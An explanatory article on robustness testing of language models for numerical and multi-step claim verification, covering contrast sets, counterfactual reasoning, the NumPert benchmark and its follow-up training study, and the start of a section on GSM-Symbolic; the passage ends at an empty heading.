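# Testing Whether Language Models Can Check Multi-Step Claims and Reason from Changed Facts

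## What it means to test a chain of claims with changed facts

Claim verification is a task in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. A system reads a statement, compares it with evidence, and decides whether the evidence supports the statement, refutes it, or does not settle it. Human fact-checkers do the same work for newspapers and online platforms. Most systems that attempt it today are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to respond to what a user types.

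A model may score high on this task because it compared the claims with the evidence, recalled the facts from its training, or reacted to telltale words. To find out which, a tester can run a robustness test, changing an input in a controlled way and checking whether the verdict changes as it should. This is fairly simple when a single number in a claim is altered, and *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025) applies the method to several hundred real claims. It is harder when the parts of a claim depend on each other, so that changing one number makes another wrong.

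### Claims, evidence and verdicts

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a collection of 185,445 claims made by altering sentences from Wikipedia. Annotators who had not seen the original sentence gave each claim one of three verdicts: supported, refuted, or not enough information. For supported and refuted claims, they also recorded the sentences that justified the verdict, which allows a stricter score that requires both the right verdict and the correct evidence. At its best, Thorne and colleagues' first system gave the right verdict for 50.91% of the claims but met the stricter standard for only 31.87%, so more than a third of its correct verdicts came without the correct evidence.

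Gold evidence is the set of passages known to settle a claim. A tester can give the model these passages or make it search for evidence itself. *CRAVE* (2025), which presents a method for verifying claims with language models, tests both arrangements, because in practice nobody has picked out the right passages in advance. Gold evidence is usually better for a robustness test. If the model has to search, a wrong verdict may result from a poor search, and the tester learns little about the model's reasoning.

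Most claims in this early collection are easy in that they need only one sentence of evidence. According to *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020), only 16.82% need more than one sentence, and only 12.15% need sentences from different pages. A multi-step claim is one whose verdict requires combining two or more pieces of evidence. The literature calls such claims "multi-hop", where a hop is one step in which a reader looks up or derives a fact and uses it in the next step.

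*HoVer* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of about 26,000 claims that each take two, three or four Wikipedia articles to check. The way its claims were lengthened shows what a hop is. One claim is that Patrick Carpentier drives a Ford Fusion, a car introduced for model year 2006, in a NASCAR racing series. Checking it takes two articles, one on the driver and one on the car. A crowd-worker then replaced the driver's name with a description, the Rookie of the Year in the 1997 CART season, so the reader has to identify Carpentier before using the article on him. Replacing the car with "the model of car Trevor Bayne drives" adds a fourth article. The longer claims assert much the same facts about Carpentier and the car, but take more steps to check.

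### The town example

Here is a more ordinary multi-step claim, invented for illustration: "From 2010 to 2020 the town grew from 40,000 to 50,000 people, a rise of 25%, faster than the national 10%." Suppose the gold evidence is two census tables for the town and a national statistical report. The sentence contains five sub-claims, or assertions that a reader can check separately.

| | Sub-claim | How a reader checks it | Depends on |
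|---|---|---|---|
| A | The town had 40,000 people in 2010 | Look it up in the 2010 census | – |
| B | The town had 50,000 people in 2020 | Look it up in the 2020 census | – |
| C | The country grew by 10% | Look it up in the national report | – |
| D | The town grew by 25% | Compute it from the two counts | A, B |
| E | The town grew faster than the country | Compare the two rates | C, D |

A, B and C stand on their own. D and E are dependent sub-claims: their truth follows from the others.

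D = (B − A) / A = (50,000 − 40,000) / 40,000 = 25%

E is true if D > C, and 25% > 10%

As a graph, the claim has four arrows: A → D, B → D, C → E and D → E. The arrows show which steps a change can affect. A different count for 2020 affects the growth rate and possibly the comparison, but not the count for 2010. A different national rate affects only the comparison. In *Break, Perturb, Build*, Geva, Wolfson and Berant (2021) put questions into a similar form, as a list of steps in which later steps refer to earlier ones by number.

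This claim includes all of its intermediate values, whereas the lengthened claim about the racing driver only describes one of them. It is also true only if all five sub-claims are true, so a reader has to do everything in the table to confirm it but can reject it at the first error.

### Perturbations and contrast sets

A perturbation is a controlled change to a claim, a question or its evidence. It is label-preserving if the correct verdict stays the same, as when the tester writes "a quarter" for "25%", and label-flipping if the correct verdict reverses. A good test contains both kinds. If every change were label-preserving, a model could get full marks by ignoring the edits and repeating its first answer. A model could also get full marks by rejecting everything if the test only turned true claims false.

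The modern form of the method comes from *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), which starts from the observation that ordinary test sets have gaps. In one well-known collection of sentence pairs, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" often occur when the sentences contradict each other but almost never when one follows from the other. A model can learn this pattern and score well without understanding either sentence. This is a shortcut, a way to reach the right answer without the reasoning the test is meant to measure. The shortcut works on both the training and test examples because the same people wrote them.

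Their remedy is to have experts make small edits to an existing test item that typically change the correct answer. One item pairs two photographs with a true sentence saying that two chow dogs of similar colour and pose are face to face in one of them. Changing "two" to "three", "chow dogs" to "cats", or "similarly-colored" to "differently-colored" makes the sentence false. Most of the words stay the same, so any shortcut that relies on them still gives the original answer, which is now wrong.

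Let x be the original item, and let d measure the distance between items. The local decision boundary around x is the set of all items x′ with d(x, x′) < ε, each with its correct label y′. A contrast set C(x) is any sample from that set, usually one in which y′ differs from the original label y. In practice, Gardner and colleagues define no numerical distance for text and let experts judge what counts as a small edit. A model is consistent on C(x) if it labels every member correctly. This is a demanding measure, since a model that is right 80% of the time, independently on each of four versions, is right on all four only 41% of the time.

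On ten datasets, the leading models of 2020 did markedly worse on contrast sets than on the original items, by up to 25%. The experts wrote their edits without consulting a model, to avoid targeting the models' weak spots. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a contrast set can reveal a model's failures but cannot prove that it has none, because nobody can write out every item in the neighbourhood.

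In the sentence about the dogs, the number, species and colour are independent, so changing one word does not affect the rest of the sentence. The smallest possible edit is often a bad one in the town claim, because its parts depend on one another.

### When a changed claim still has one right verdict

Suppose a tester changes 50,000 to 60,000 and nothing else. The claim now reads: "From 2010 to 2020 the town grew from 40,000 to 60,000 people, a rise of 25%, faster than the national 10%." The tester wants to know whether the model will compare 60,000 with the 2020 census figure of 50,000 and answer "refuted".

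The model may well answer "refuted", but it can do so without the census. Going from 40,000 to 60,000 is a rise of 50%, and the claimed rise is 25%, so arithmetic alone is enough to reject the claim. Changing the census to 60,000 as well and expecting the verdict "supported" doesn't help. The evidence would then imply a rise of 50% while the claimed rise is still 25%, so the answer key would be wrong and a model that reasoned correctly would lose a point.

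A perturbation of a multi-step claim is well-posed if it avoids this kind of trouble, which comes to four conditions:

1. Given the evidence and the stated conventions, exactly one verdict is correct.
2. Every dependent sub-claim has the value that follows from the changed facts.
3. A reader who has only the claim, and no evidence, can find no contradiction in it.
4. Reaching the verdict still takes every step of the chain.

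Jiang and colleagues had difficulty giving each claim a single correct verdict. One of their examples is the claim "Christian Bale starred in a 2010 movie directed by an American director". According to the evidence, the English director Christopher Nolan directed *The Dark Knight* in 2010 (the film actually came out in 2008). The better verdict is "not enough information", because Bale could have made another film that year with an American director. But the conflict between "English" and "American" makes it easy to choose "refuted" instead. Trained annotators with a long list of rules could not reliably tell the two verdicts apart. In a check of 100 claims, a further annotator agreed with the majority's verdict only 63% of the time. Jiang and colleagues therefore merged "refuted" and "not enough information" into one verdict, "not supported", and agreement rose to 90%. The drawback is that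 a model no longer loses marks for failing to tell a contradiction from a gap in the evidence.

Stated conventions matter for the same reason. If the census count is 49,870, whether "50,000" is true depends on how much rounding the test allows. Somebody has to set that limit beforehand and tell the model what it is.

The same collection gives an idea of how much contradictions and clues that are visible without the evidence can contribute. Jiang and colleagues trained BERT, a language model that is small by present standards, to give the verdicts. It was right on 81.2% of the claims with gold evidence, 73.7% with evidence that their own search system had found, and 63.7% with no evidence. Half of the claims in the evaluation sets are supported and half are not, so guessing would yield 50%. A model given only the claim can therefore gain nearly 14 of the 31 points by which the model with gold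 evidence beats guessing. Jiang and colleagues take the figure as a sign that clues in the claims are limited, which seems a generous reading. Some of the 14 points may also come from facts BERT had already learned, since it was trained on Wikipedia. A tester who wants to know how much of a score comes from reading the evidence has to run the test once without it.

The condition that every step remain necessary is the easiest to overlook. The edit to 60,000 fails this condition too, even if the tester corrects the percentage to 50%. The 2020 census is enough to refute the claim, so a reader doesn't need the 2010 census, the division or the national report. This is an example of the asymmetry between confirming and rejecting. A false value printed in the claim reduces a five-part problem to a single look-up. Jiang and colleagues took some precautions against changes in the evidence a claim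 calls for. They barred their annotators from replacing the titles of the supporting articles and from swapping one place for another, since changing "Manhattan" to "New York" adds the fact that Manhattan is in New York. Those rules keep the set of relevant documents the same, but they do not guarantee that a reader needs all of the documents to see that the claim is false.

One way to keep every step necessary is to change the evidence along with the claim. If the census gives 60,000 and the claim gives 60,000 and 50%, the correct verdict is "supported", and a reader has to work through the whole table to be sure of it. But the claim and its evidence then describe a town that does not exist, which creates a separate problem.

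### What else changes when one fact changes

A counterfactual describes a world in which at least one fact differs from the real one. Testers like counterfactuals because they make the text conflict with a model's parametric knowledge, which is what it remembers from training. If the real town had 50,000 people and the document says 60,000, a model that answers from memory will use 50,000, which shows that it didn't rely on the document.

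Changing one fact does not determine which other facts change with it. If the town had 60,000 people in 2020, it may have had 40,000 in 2010, as in reality, and grown by 50%, or it may have had 48,000 in 2010 and grown by 25%, as in reality. Both are arithmetically sound, and each keeps one real fact by changing another. A model asked how fast the town grew could defend either answer, so the question is no use in a test. The national growth rate might change too. If the extra 10,000 people moved from elsewhere in the country, the national total is unaffected. If they came from abroad, a country that would have grown from 100 million to 110 million grows to 110.01 million instead, and the rate is 10.01% rather than 10%.

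Philosophers have worked for decades on the question of "which facts stay and which facts go" when we suppose something false (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Counterfactuals*, 2019).

The best-known answer, from David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, relies on similarity between possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. On this account, "If P had been the case, Q would have been the case" is true if Q holds in all of the worlds where P holds that are most similar to ours. So one should change as little as possible, which requires a way to compare the sizes of different changes. Lewis at first appealed to our ordinary sense of overall similarity, but in the town example that doesn't settle whether a world with a different 2010 count is more or less like ours than a world with a different growth rate.

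Kit Fine raised a more serious problem. "If Nixon had pressed the button there would have been a nuclear holocaust" seems true, but a world in which Nixon presses the button and a faulty wire prevents the launch is far more like ours than a world in ruins, so the account makes the sentence false. Lewis responded in 1979 by ranking the criteria for similarity between worlds. The most important is avoiding large and widespread violations of natural law, followed by keeping the largest possible stretch of history exactly as it was, and then avoiding even small violations of law. Rough resemblance in particular facts counts for little or nothing.

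The ranking handles the Nixon case, since the faulty wire is a small violation of law that achieves only rough resemblance. It also helps with the town. The world with 40,000 people in 2010 matches ours for longer than the world with 48,000, so we keep the 2010 count and give up the growth rate. The ranking helps less with the national rate, because that rate belongs to the same decade as the change and we have no firm reason to keep it. A well-known example has the same structure. Someone invites you to bet on heads, you decline, and the coin comes up heads. "If you had bet on heads, you would have won" sounds plainly true, but only if the result of the toss stays fixed, and the toss came after the two histories parted. Lewis admitted that he did not know why such cases come out differently.

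The computer scientist Judea Pearl bases counterfactuals on dependence between variables rather than on similarity. In *Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013), a model M consists of background variables U, further variables V, and an equation for each variable in V that determines its value from the other variables. To find what Y would have been if X had been x, one replaces the equation for X with the constant x and solves the altered model Mₓ. Yₓ(u) denotes the solution for Y in Mₓ when the background conditions are u. If those conditions are uncertain, one first uses what is known about the actual case to update one's beliefs about U (abduction), then replaces the equation (action) and computes Y (prediction).

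*Causal Models* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses a gas grill as an example. The level of the flame depends on the gas and the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame and on whether there is meat on the grill. The gas is on high, and the meat comes out well done. If we stipulate that the flame is low, the meat comes out rare, but the gas stays on high because changing the flame changes only its effects, not its causes.

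Setting B to 60,000 in the town graph leaves the 2010 count (A) at 40,000 and the national rate (C) at 10%, because no arrow leads from B to either. D depends on B and becomes 50%. E depends on D and remains true because 50% is more than 10%. A tester can compute this single answer mechanically by setting one value, keeping whatever does not depend on it, and recomputing whatever does. The same method works for the coin, since the toss does not depend on the bet. However, somebody has to supply the arrows. Leaving out the arrow from town to country is itself a convention, which is harmless as long as the test rounds to whole percentages.

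Pearl's rule does not always match ordinary speech. The philosopher Eric Hiddleston describes a cannon that gives off a flash and a bang together when someone lights it. Suppose nobody has lit it. "If there had been a flash, there would have been a bang" sounds true, because we assume that someone would have lit the fuse. Pearl's rule stipulates the flash and cuts its connection with the fuse. The fuse stays unlit and there is no bang, so the sentence is false. A model that reasons back to the fuse is following a different convention, and a test that marks its answer wrong should have specified which convention to use.

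In the town example, the growth rate depends on the two population counts by definition, not by cause. The same kind of graph can represent dependence that is not causal, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which gives the example of a set whose existence depends on the existence of its member. But a definition restricts which values a tester may set. A tester can override the grill's gas supply and set the flame directly, for instance by pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it. A town whose population goes from 40,000 to 50,000 has grown by 25%, and a tester who wants a different percentage has to change one of the counts and work forward from there.

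## Changing the numbers in a single claim: NumPert

*NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, December 2025) changes the numbers in claims that professional fact-checkers had already investigated, and leaves the evidence unchanged. The correct verdict is obvious for some of these changes, but for others it depends on conventions that nobody told the models.

### Real claims and fact-checkers' articles

The claims come from *QuanTemp* (V, Anand and colleagues, 2024), which gathered 15,514 claims containing numbers or dates from 45 fact-checking organisations, including PolitiFact and Snopes. It converted the organisations' different ratings into three verdicts: true, false and conflicting. About 58% of the claims are false and 19% are true, because fact-checkers concentrate on false information.

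The collection has two kinds of evidence. One is a set of 423,320 snippets from the web, from which V and colleagues excluded fact-checking sites. The other, which they call gold evidence, is the fact-checkers' own explanation of their verdict. Aarnes and Setty used these explanations but cut out the summaries so that a model couldn't find the verdict there. They also dropped the conflicting claims as too ambiguous, which left 260 true claims and 604 false ones.

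Removing the summary does not remove every clue, because a fact-checker's article usually quotes the claim it is about. For example, one of the false claims is a tweet by Senator Bernie Sanders saying that 36,000 people a year will die if Republicans repeal the Affordable Care Act, and the evidence includes the tweet word for word. If a tester changed 36,000 to another number, a model could spot the change by comparing the claim with the quotation, without considering how many people would die.

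### Six ways to change a number

Software finds the numbers in each claim and changes them in six ways. Three have one version that keeps the claim's label and another that flips it, and the other three only turn true claims false.

| Change | Version that should stay true | Version that should become false | True claims flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeration | Write the number in words: "12" becomes "twelve" | Raise the number by 10%, then write it in words | 213 |
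| Approximation | Round it and add "about": "1,025 dollars" becomes "about 1000 dollars" | Multiply it by 0.5, 0.6, 1.4 or 1.5, then round it and add "about" | 170 |
| Range | Give a range from 10% below to 10% above | Give a range that excludes the number | 188 |
| Random replacement | – | Substitute a random number of the same length: "100,000" becomes "423,823" | 213 |
| Masking | – | Replace the number with # signs | 213 |
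| Negative number | – | Put a minus sign before a percentage | 51 |

Aarnes and Setty checked the changed claims by hand and discarded the invalid ones. They also changed the numbers in the false claims, assuming the claims would remain false.

NumPert includes label-flipping versions, unlike *FACTEVAL* (Mamta and Cocarascu, 2025), another test from the same year. *FACTEVAL* makes 16 kinds of change to the words and characters of claims from the FEVER collection, such as typing errors, repeated words and numbers written out in words. None of the changes should affect the verdict, so the test shows whether a model copes with messy text but not whether it checks the numbers. Writing out the numbers lowered the accuracy of Mistral 7B, a small model, from 73% to 70%, while replacing half of the letters with similar-looking digits and symbols lowered it to 47%.

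### Three prompts and what the models did

Each model was tested with three kinds of prompt. The zero-shot prompt tells the model to act as a professional fact-checker and use the evidence to classify the claim as true or false. The two-shot prompt adds one true and one false example. The perturbation-aware prompt instead adds a warning that the numbers in the evidence may not match the claim, followed by six short examples, one for each kind of change, all with the correct answer "false". In one of them, the claim gives the height of the Eiffel Tower as 351 metres and the evidence gives it as 330.

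The strongest models in the study were the leading commercial ones of mid-2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the zero-shot prompt, GPT-5 gave the right verdict on 76% of the original true claims and 95% of the original false ones. It correctly rejected 89% of the claims with a random replacement and did about as well on wrong approximations, wrong ranges and wrong numbers written as words. But it rejected only 33% of the claims with a negative number and 20% of those with a masked number.

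Other models showed a similar pattern. With the zero-shot prompt, none rejected more than 26% of the masked claims, and Llama 3.3 70B did best on negative numbers, at 63%. Changes that should not have affected the verdict caused fewer errors, with some exceptions. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash, without its optional reasoning step, accepted 83% of the true claims in their original form but only 44% when a correct range replaced the exact number.

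Aarnes and Setty also looked at the reasoning that some models write out before answering. When Qwen3-32B was wrong, its reasoning averaged 876 tokens (short pieces of text), compared with 397 when it was right. In one case, the number of veterans was 34,000 in the claim and at most 23,000 in the evidence. The model wrote nearly 7,000 tokens, in which the number 23,000 appeared 198 times. Aarnes and Setty conclude that long reasoning and long evidence make models fail. But the difficulty of the claims could also explain these figures, since a hard claim can lead to both more reasoning and more mistakes. To separate the two explanations, a tester would have to vary the length of the evidence while keeping the claim the same.

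### A model that always answers "false"

Aarnes and Setty measure robustness by comparing a model's accuracy on the original true claims with its accuracy on the changed ones. By this measure, GPT-5 gains 13 points on random replacement, going from 76% to 89%. The gain is more likely to come from GPT-5's tendency to answer "false", which is wrong for every original claim and right for every flipped one, than from the changed claims being easier to judge.

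Let *a* be a model's accuracy on the original true claims and *b* its accuracy on the flipped versions. The reported score is b − a. Now suppose that a model ignores the claim and answers "false" with probability p. Then a = 1 − p and b = p, so

b − a = 2p − 1

A model that always answers "false" has p = 1 and gains 100 points, the highest score possible.

It is more informative to ask how much more often the model answers "false" after the change. Before the change, it answers "false" to a share 1 − a of the true claims, and afterwards to a share b. The rise is

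b − (1 − a) = a + b − 1

This is zero for any model that ignores the claim, whatever p is, and 100 points for a perfect model. Here are both measures for GPT-5 with the zero-shot prompt, where a is 76.2%.

| Change | Flipped claims rejected (b) | Reported score (b − a) | Rise in "false" answers (a + b − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation | 93.5% | +17.4 | 69.7 |
| Range | 92.0% | +15.9 | 68.2 |
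| Random replacement | 89.2% | +13.1 | 65.4 |
| Numeration | 86.4% | +10.2 | 62.5 |
| Negative number | 33.3% | −42.8 | 9.5 |
| Masking | 19.7% | −56.4 | −4.1 |

The last column is approximate, because *a* covers all 260 true claims but each kind of change covers only some of them. It confirms that GPT-5 noticed most of the wrong numbers, and shows that masking a number had almost no effect on its answers.

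The choice of measure can change which model looks better. On random replacement, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose 14 points without its reasoning step, from 83% on the original claims to 97% on the changed ones, and 18 points with it, from 72% to 90%. The reported score makes the reasoning version look more robust, although it was less accurate on both sets of claims. The version without reasoning looks better when measured by the rise in "false" answers, which was 79 points, compared with 61 with reasoning.

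The same problem affects one of the study's main findings, that examples of changed claims help models to recover. A prompt with six examples, all false, might make models answer "false" more often to everything. This is roughly what happened to Gemini with reasoning on. On approximations, its reported score improved from +17 to +29, but its accuracy on the original true claims fell from 72% to 63%, and the rise in "false" answers shrank from 60 points to 55. On negative numbers the examples helped, and the rise grew from 30 points to 51. Qwen3-32B without reasoning improved on all six kinds of change, most on masking, where the rise went from 1 point to 47, but it became worse at accepting correct ranges, falling from 62% to 44%.

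Gardner and colleagues' consistency measure would avoid the problem because it counts a model as correct only when it judges both the original and the changed claim correctly, which a model that always answers "false" never does.

### Masked and negative numbers

The perturbation-aware prompt includes the example claim "The Wembley Stadium in London has a seating capacity of ######". The evidence gives a capacity of 90,000, and the answer key lists the claim as false. But the claim doesn't conflict with the evidence, because whether it is true depends on the missing number. A human fact-checker would probably ask what that number was.

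The natural verdict on a masked claim is "unverifiable", the word Aarnes and Setty use when they discuss the errors, but the prompt does not offer that option. One masked claim says that state offices bought more than $######### worth of vehicles. With the zero-shot prompt, Gemini treated the # signs as a placeholder, found a figure of more than $11 million in the evidence, and answered "true". With the perturbation-aware prompt, it called the claim "inherently un-verifiable" and answered "false". It read the evidence correctly both times and differed only in how it handled the missing number.

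If masking tested numerical reasoning, newer models should do better on masked claims. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026) ran almost the same test with GPT-5.4 Pro, which rejected 17% of the masked claims, slightly fewer than GPT-5. One can reasonably want a fact-checking model to point out a missing number rather than fill it in silently. A test could measure this fairly by offering a third verdict for claims that cannot be checked.

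The same question applies, less strongly, to the negative numbers. Aarnes and Setty report that models often treated the minus sign as a typo or a stray hyphen. That reading is sensible for "an unemployment rate of −4%", since unemployment cannot be negative, but mistaken for "an inflation rate of −2.9%", since prices sometimes fall. The probe gives one score for both kinds of claim.

That score is also based on only 51 claims, so each claim counts for about two percentage points. GPT-5 got 17 right. If the 51 claims are a random sample, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 47%. OpenAI's o3 scored 25% and GPT-5 scored 33%, a difference of only four claims.

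### How far off a number has to be

A claim can be slightly wrong and still be acceptable in conversation, so a test needs a rule for how much error to allow. *NumPert* has several such rules. A number that is 10% too high makes a claim false in the numeration probe, but a range that extends 10% either side of the correct number leaves the claim true in the range probe.

These rules are logically consistent. If the correct figure is 100, "one hundred and ten" is wrong and "between 90 and 110" is right, because the range includes 100. But a model that treats figures within 10% of each other as equivalent, as people often do, will pass one probe and fail the other. The approximation rule allows even larger errors, since rounding to the nearest ten can turn 14 into "about 10", which is 29% too low and is supposed to count as true. Neither the zero-shot nor the two-shot prompt specifies how much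 error to allow.

Aarnes and Setty describe one error that Gemini made in the zero-shot test, on a claim about federal aid per COVID-19 case. The claim gave one figure as "more than three hundred and thirty thousand dollars", where the evidence had $300,000, and another as "about thirteen thousand, two hundred dollars", where the evidence had $12,000. Gemini noticed the differences, called them minor, and judged the claim essentially true. It compared the numbers correctly but accepted a larger difference than the answer key allowed.

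The size of the change also complicates comparisons between probes. DeepSeek-R1-32B rejected 89% of wrong approximations but only 56% of wrong numbers in words. Aarnes and Setty suggest that models like this one rely too much on how a number is written. But a wrong approximation is 40% to 50% off before rounding, while a wrong number in words is 10% off, so wrong numbers in words might be harder because of the words, the smaller error, or both. Aarnes and Setty later found that the size of the error does matter. An untrained Qwen3-8B was right on 88% of changed claims whose numbers were off by up to 10%, and on 97% of those off by more than 100%.

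Claims with a bound, such as "more than 2 million", need even more care. If the correct figure is 2.5 million, raising the claimed number by 10% gives "more than 2.2 million", which is still true. People checking by hand should catch such cases but can easily miss them. Aarnes and Setty criticise a model for failing to reject the claim that, of more than 2 million work opportunities, young people took up more than 1 million. The figures in the evidence are 2.5 million and 1.1 million, so the claim as printed is true.

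### Why no false claim became true

All the flips go from true to false. Aarnes and Setty did not try the reverse because a claim can be false for several reasons, and constructing a true version is often not feasible.

An example from V and colleagues shows the difficulty. The claim is that under a Republican tax plan, "U.S. families making $86k see avg tax increase of $794". The evidence confirms both numbers but shows that the increase would affect only 8 million households earning up to about $86,000, a small share of the total. The claim is false because it implies that such families in general would pay more, so changing $86,000 or $794 would not make it true.

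Correcting a number makes a false claim true only if the number is the only error. Testers can ensure this by writing multi-step claims with one false part, but real claims may contain several errors. Changing a number may also accidentally make a claim true when it is meant to stay false. For example, if the claim gives 100 and the correct number is 110, the numeration rule corrects it.

Without these changes, a model can pass every label-flipping test in *NumPert* by treating numbers as suspect, and those tests don't measure whether it can recognize when a correction has made a claim true.

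### Training a model on changed numbers

In the 2026 follow-up, Aarnes and Setty tested whether training can fix the weaknesses. They used Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and is small by current standards. They kept its weights fixed and trained a small addition to them, a standard method called low-rank adaptation. For a weight matrix W, they trained two much thinner matrices, B and A, and used W + BA in place of W. They trained one version on unchanged claims only and another on equal amounts of unchanged and changed claims.

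These are the results on the label-flipping changes, together with those on the original claims.

| Model | Original true claims | Original false claims | Flipped claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, zero-shot | 78.1% | 95.3% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 86.4% | 94.3% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on unchanged claims | 95.8% | 96.8% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on changed claims too | 93.2% | 97.4% | 97.7% |

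The model in the third row, trained on unchanged claims, told true claims from false ones almost perfectly, so it would have ranked best of the first three on an ordinary test. Yet when Aarnes and Setty changed the numbers in the true claims, it still answered "true" more than 90% of the time. It had therefore learned to predict the fact-checkers' verdicts with little comparison of numbers. Aarnes and Setty say that it learned to confirm the wording of the original claim. The articles probably helped, since an article written to debunk a claim tends to read like a debunking throughout, even without its summary.

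The comparison with GPT-5.4 Pro needs adjusting for masked claims, which make up about a fifth of the flipped ones. The answer key counts them as false, but nothing given to GPT-5.4 Pro indicated this. Without them, GPT-5.4 Pro scores about 87% and the small trained model about 97%, though the trained model was tested on claims like those it was trained on.

Aarnes and Setty also left out one kind of change at a time during training. Leaving out approximations, ranges or random replacements made little difference, which is good evidence that the model learned something general about comparing numbers. But when they left out masking, the model rejected only 13% of masked claims, while it rejected at least 95% of every other kind. It needed examples of masked claims to learn to treat a missing number as false.

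It is less clear what the model learned about small errors. Training helped most with these, with a gain of 7.5 points for errors of up to 10% and 2.9 points for errors above 100%. Aarnes and Setty argue that a model that had only learned to recognise artificial edits would have improved equally on all of them, or most on the crudest ones. But the untrained model was already right on 97% of the crudest edits, so it had little room to improve there. The tolerance rule also matters most for small errors, so a model that had only learned to count a 10% error as false would show the same pattern.

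The extra training included no Spanish examples, but it raised accuracy on true Spanish claims with a changed number from 74% to 97%. The 74% is uncertain because, before this training, the model gave a usable answer to only 175 of the 717 claims. On true claims whose numbers had changed only in form, accuracy stayed at 79% to 80%. The Spanish claims were changed in the same ways as the training data, apart from masking, so the results show that the skill transfers to another language, but not whether it transfers to another kind of test.

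### When the evidence changes instead

Aarnes and Setty also run a different kind of test using VitaminC, a collection built around revisions to Wikipedia. It pairs one claim with two versions of the same Wikipedia sentence, from before and after an edit. They selected pairs in which a number differs between the two versions and the claim is true according to one and false according to the other. Nobody has to repair a false claim, because the edit to the evidence changes whether the claim is true. They also report pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model judges the claim correctly against both versions, so a model that always answers "false" scores zero.

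| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 91.0% | 84.3% |
| Trained on changed claims | 78.4% | 54.5% |
| Trained on VitaminC | 98.1% | 96.6% |
| Trained on both | 98.3% | 97.2% |

Training on changed claims made the model considerably worse at this test. Its most common error was to accept claims that it should have rejected. For example, it took "$24.9 million" as support for "grossed more than $25 million". Aarnes and Setty conclude that the model checks whether two numbers are roughly equal, instead of whether the number in the evidence satisfies the claim. This works on their own changed claims, where a correct number is close to the evidence and a wrong one is further away, but it fails when the claim sets a threshold.

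Another possible cause of some of the gap is that the untrained model writes several hundred tokens of reasoning before it answers, while the trained one gives only a verdict. Instructing it to reason step by step did not restore the reasoning. A prompt that explained the mistake about thresholds recovered about half of the lost accuracy. The evidence is also much shorter, with a median of 26 words, compared with 535 for the fact-checkers' articles.

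The model trained only on VitaminC also did worse on the other kind of data. It scored 81% on the original and changed claims from the fact-checkers, compared with 98% for the model trained on changed claims. A model trained on both kinds of data did slightly better on each test than the model trained only on that test's kind of data.

So the model did learn a form of verification, because it could compare numbers even with new kinds of change and in another language. But what it learned was narrow and fitted to the rules of the probes, including one about masked numbers that has little to do with verification. A high score after such training is therefore weak evidence of how the model will do on a test with different rules.

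Aarnes and Setty acknowledge several limits. They trained only Qwen3 models, ran each experiment once, and always gave the models the right evidence. Their changes do not cover unit conversions, calculations with dates, or numbers in tables. They also cannot say what happens inside the model when the training works.

### Extending the method to longer claims

Aarnes and Setty end *NumPert* by proposing four extensions: changing the evidence, targeting individual sub-claims, testing multi-hop reasoning, and testing counterfactual scenarios. VitaminC covers part of the first, but they still list changing the claim and the evidence together as an open problem.

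Work on sub-claims began with finding evidence. When V and colleagues split claims into questions and searched for evidence on each, their system's score rose from 52.5 to 57.1 on a 100-point scale that weights the three verdicts equally. The gain was largest for claims that compare quantities. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (V, Prabhu and Anand, 2025) provides a newer dataset of numerical claims with relevant evidence for each one. Neither project changes just one sub-claim to test whether the verdict changes accordingly.

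The existing rules would not work for that purpose. As the claim about COVID-19 aid shows, the numeration rule can raise several numbers at once. Applied to the claim about the growing town, it would change 40,000 to 44,000, 50,000 to 55,000, 25% to 27.5% and 10% to 11%. But a rise from 44,000 to 55,000 is still 25%, so the new claim contradicts itself and a model could reject it without reading the census. To avoid this, the software would have to follow the claim's graph of dependencies instead of changing each number separately.

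## Changing the numbers in multi-step arithmetic problems: GSM-Symbolic

Software can follow dependencies most easily in school word problems, where a short formula gives the answer. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) turned 100 such problems into templates, so that a program can change the numbers and recompute the answer each time. Their conclusion that the language models of 2024 match patterns and do not truly reason has held up less well than their method.

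The problems come from GSM8K, a collection of more than 8,000 grade-school math questions that need only the four basic operations. Because GSM8K is popular, its test questions may be in the models' training data.

### How a template works

Here is an invented example of a template: "A school takes {n} pupils on a trip. {c} of them go by car, and the rest split equally between {b} buses. How many pupils are on each bus?"

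answer = (n − c) / b

| Pupils (n) | By car (c) | Buses (b) | Answer | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 | 3 | 14 | Original problem |
| 59 | 8 | 3 | 17 | Valid |
| 52 | 8 | 3 | 14⅔ | Fractional number of pupils |
| 50 | 56 | 3 | −2 | More pupils in cars than on the trip |

To exclude the bad rows, the program requires n − c to be divisible by b and c to be smaller than n. Divisibility alone would not exclude the last row, because −2 is a whole number. The program picks values at random, discards any that break either condition, and applies the formula to the rest.

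Conditions on the numbers rule out many values. With 8 pupils in cars and three buses, only seven of the twenty values of n from 40 to 59 work. A tester who wants 50 versions of the problem has to vary the other numbers too or allow a wider range, which usually means larger numbers.

One GSM-Symbolic template starts from a problem about Sophie, who has 31 blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. A new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62, so the tube holds 14 balls. The template varies the name, the relative and the numbers. The first three numbers lie between 5 and 100, the total lies between 100 and 500, and the answer lies between 85 and 200. The first three numbers and the answer must add up to the total.

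Mirzadeh and colleagues used a program to check that the original numbers satisfied each template's conditions and produced the original answer. They also read ten random versions of each problem and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

### Results for names, numbers and added clauses

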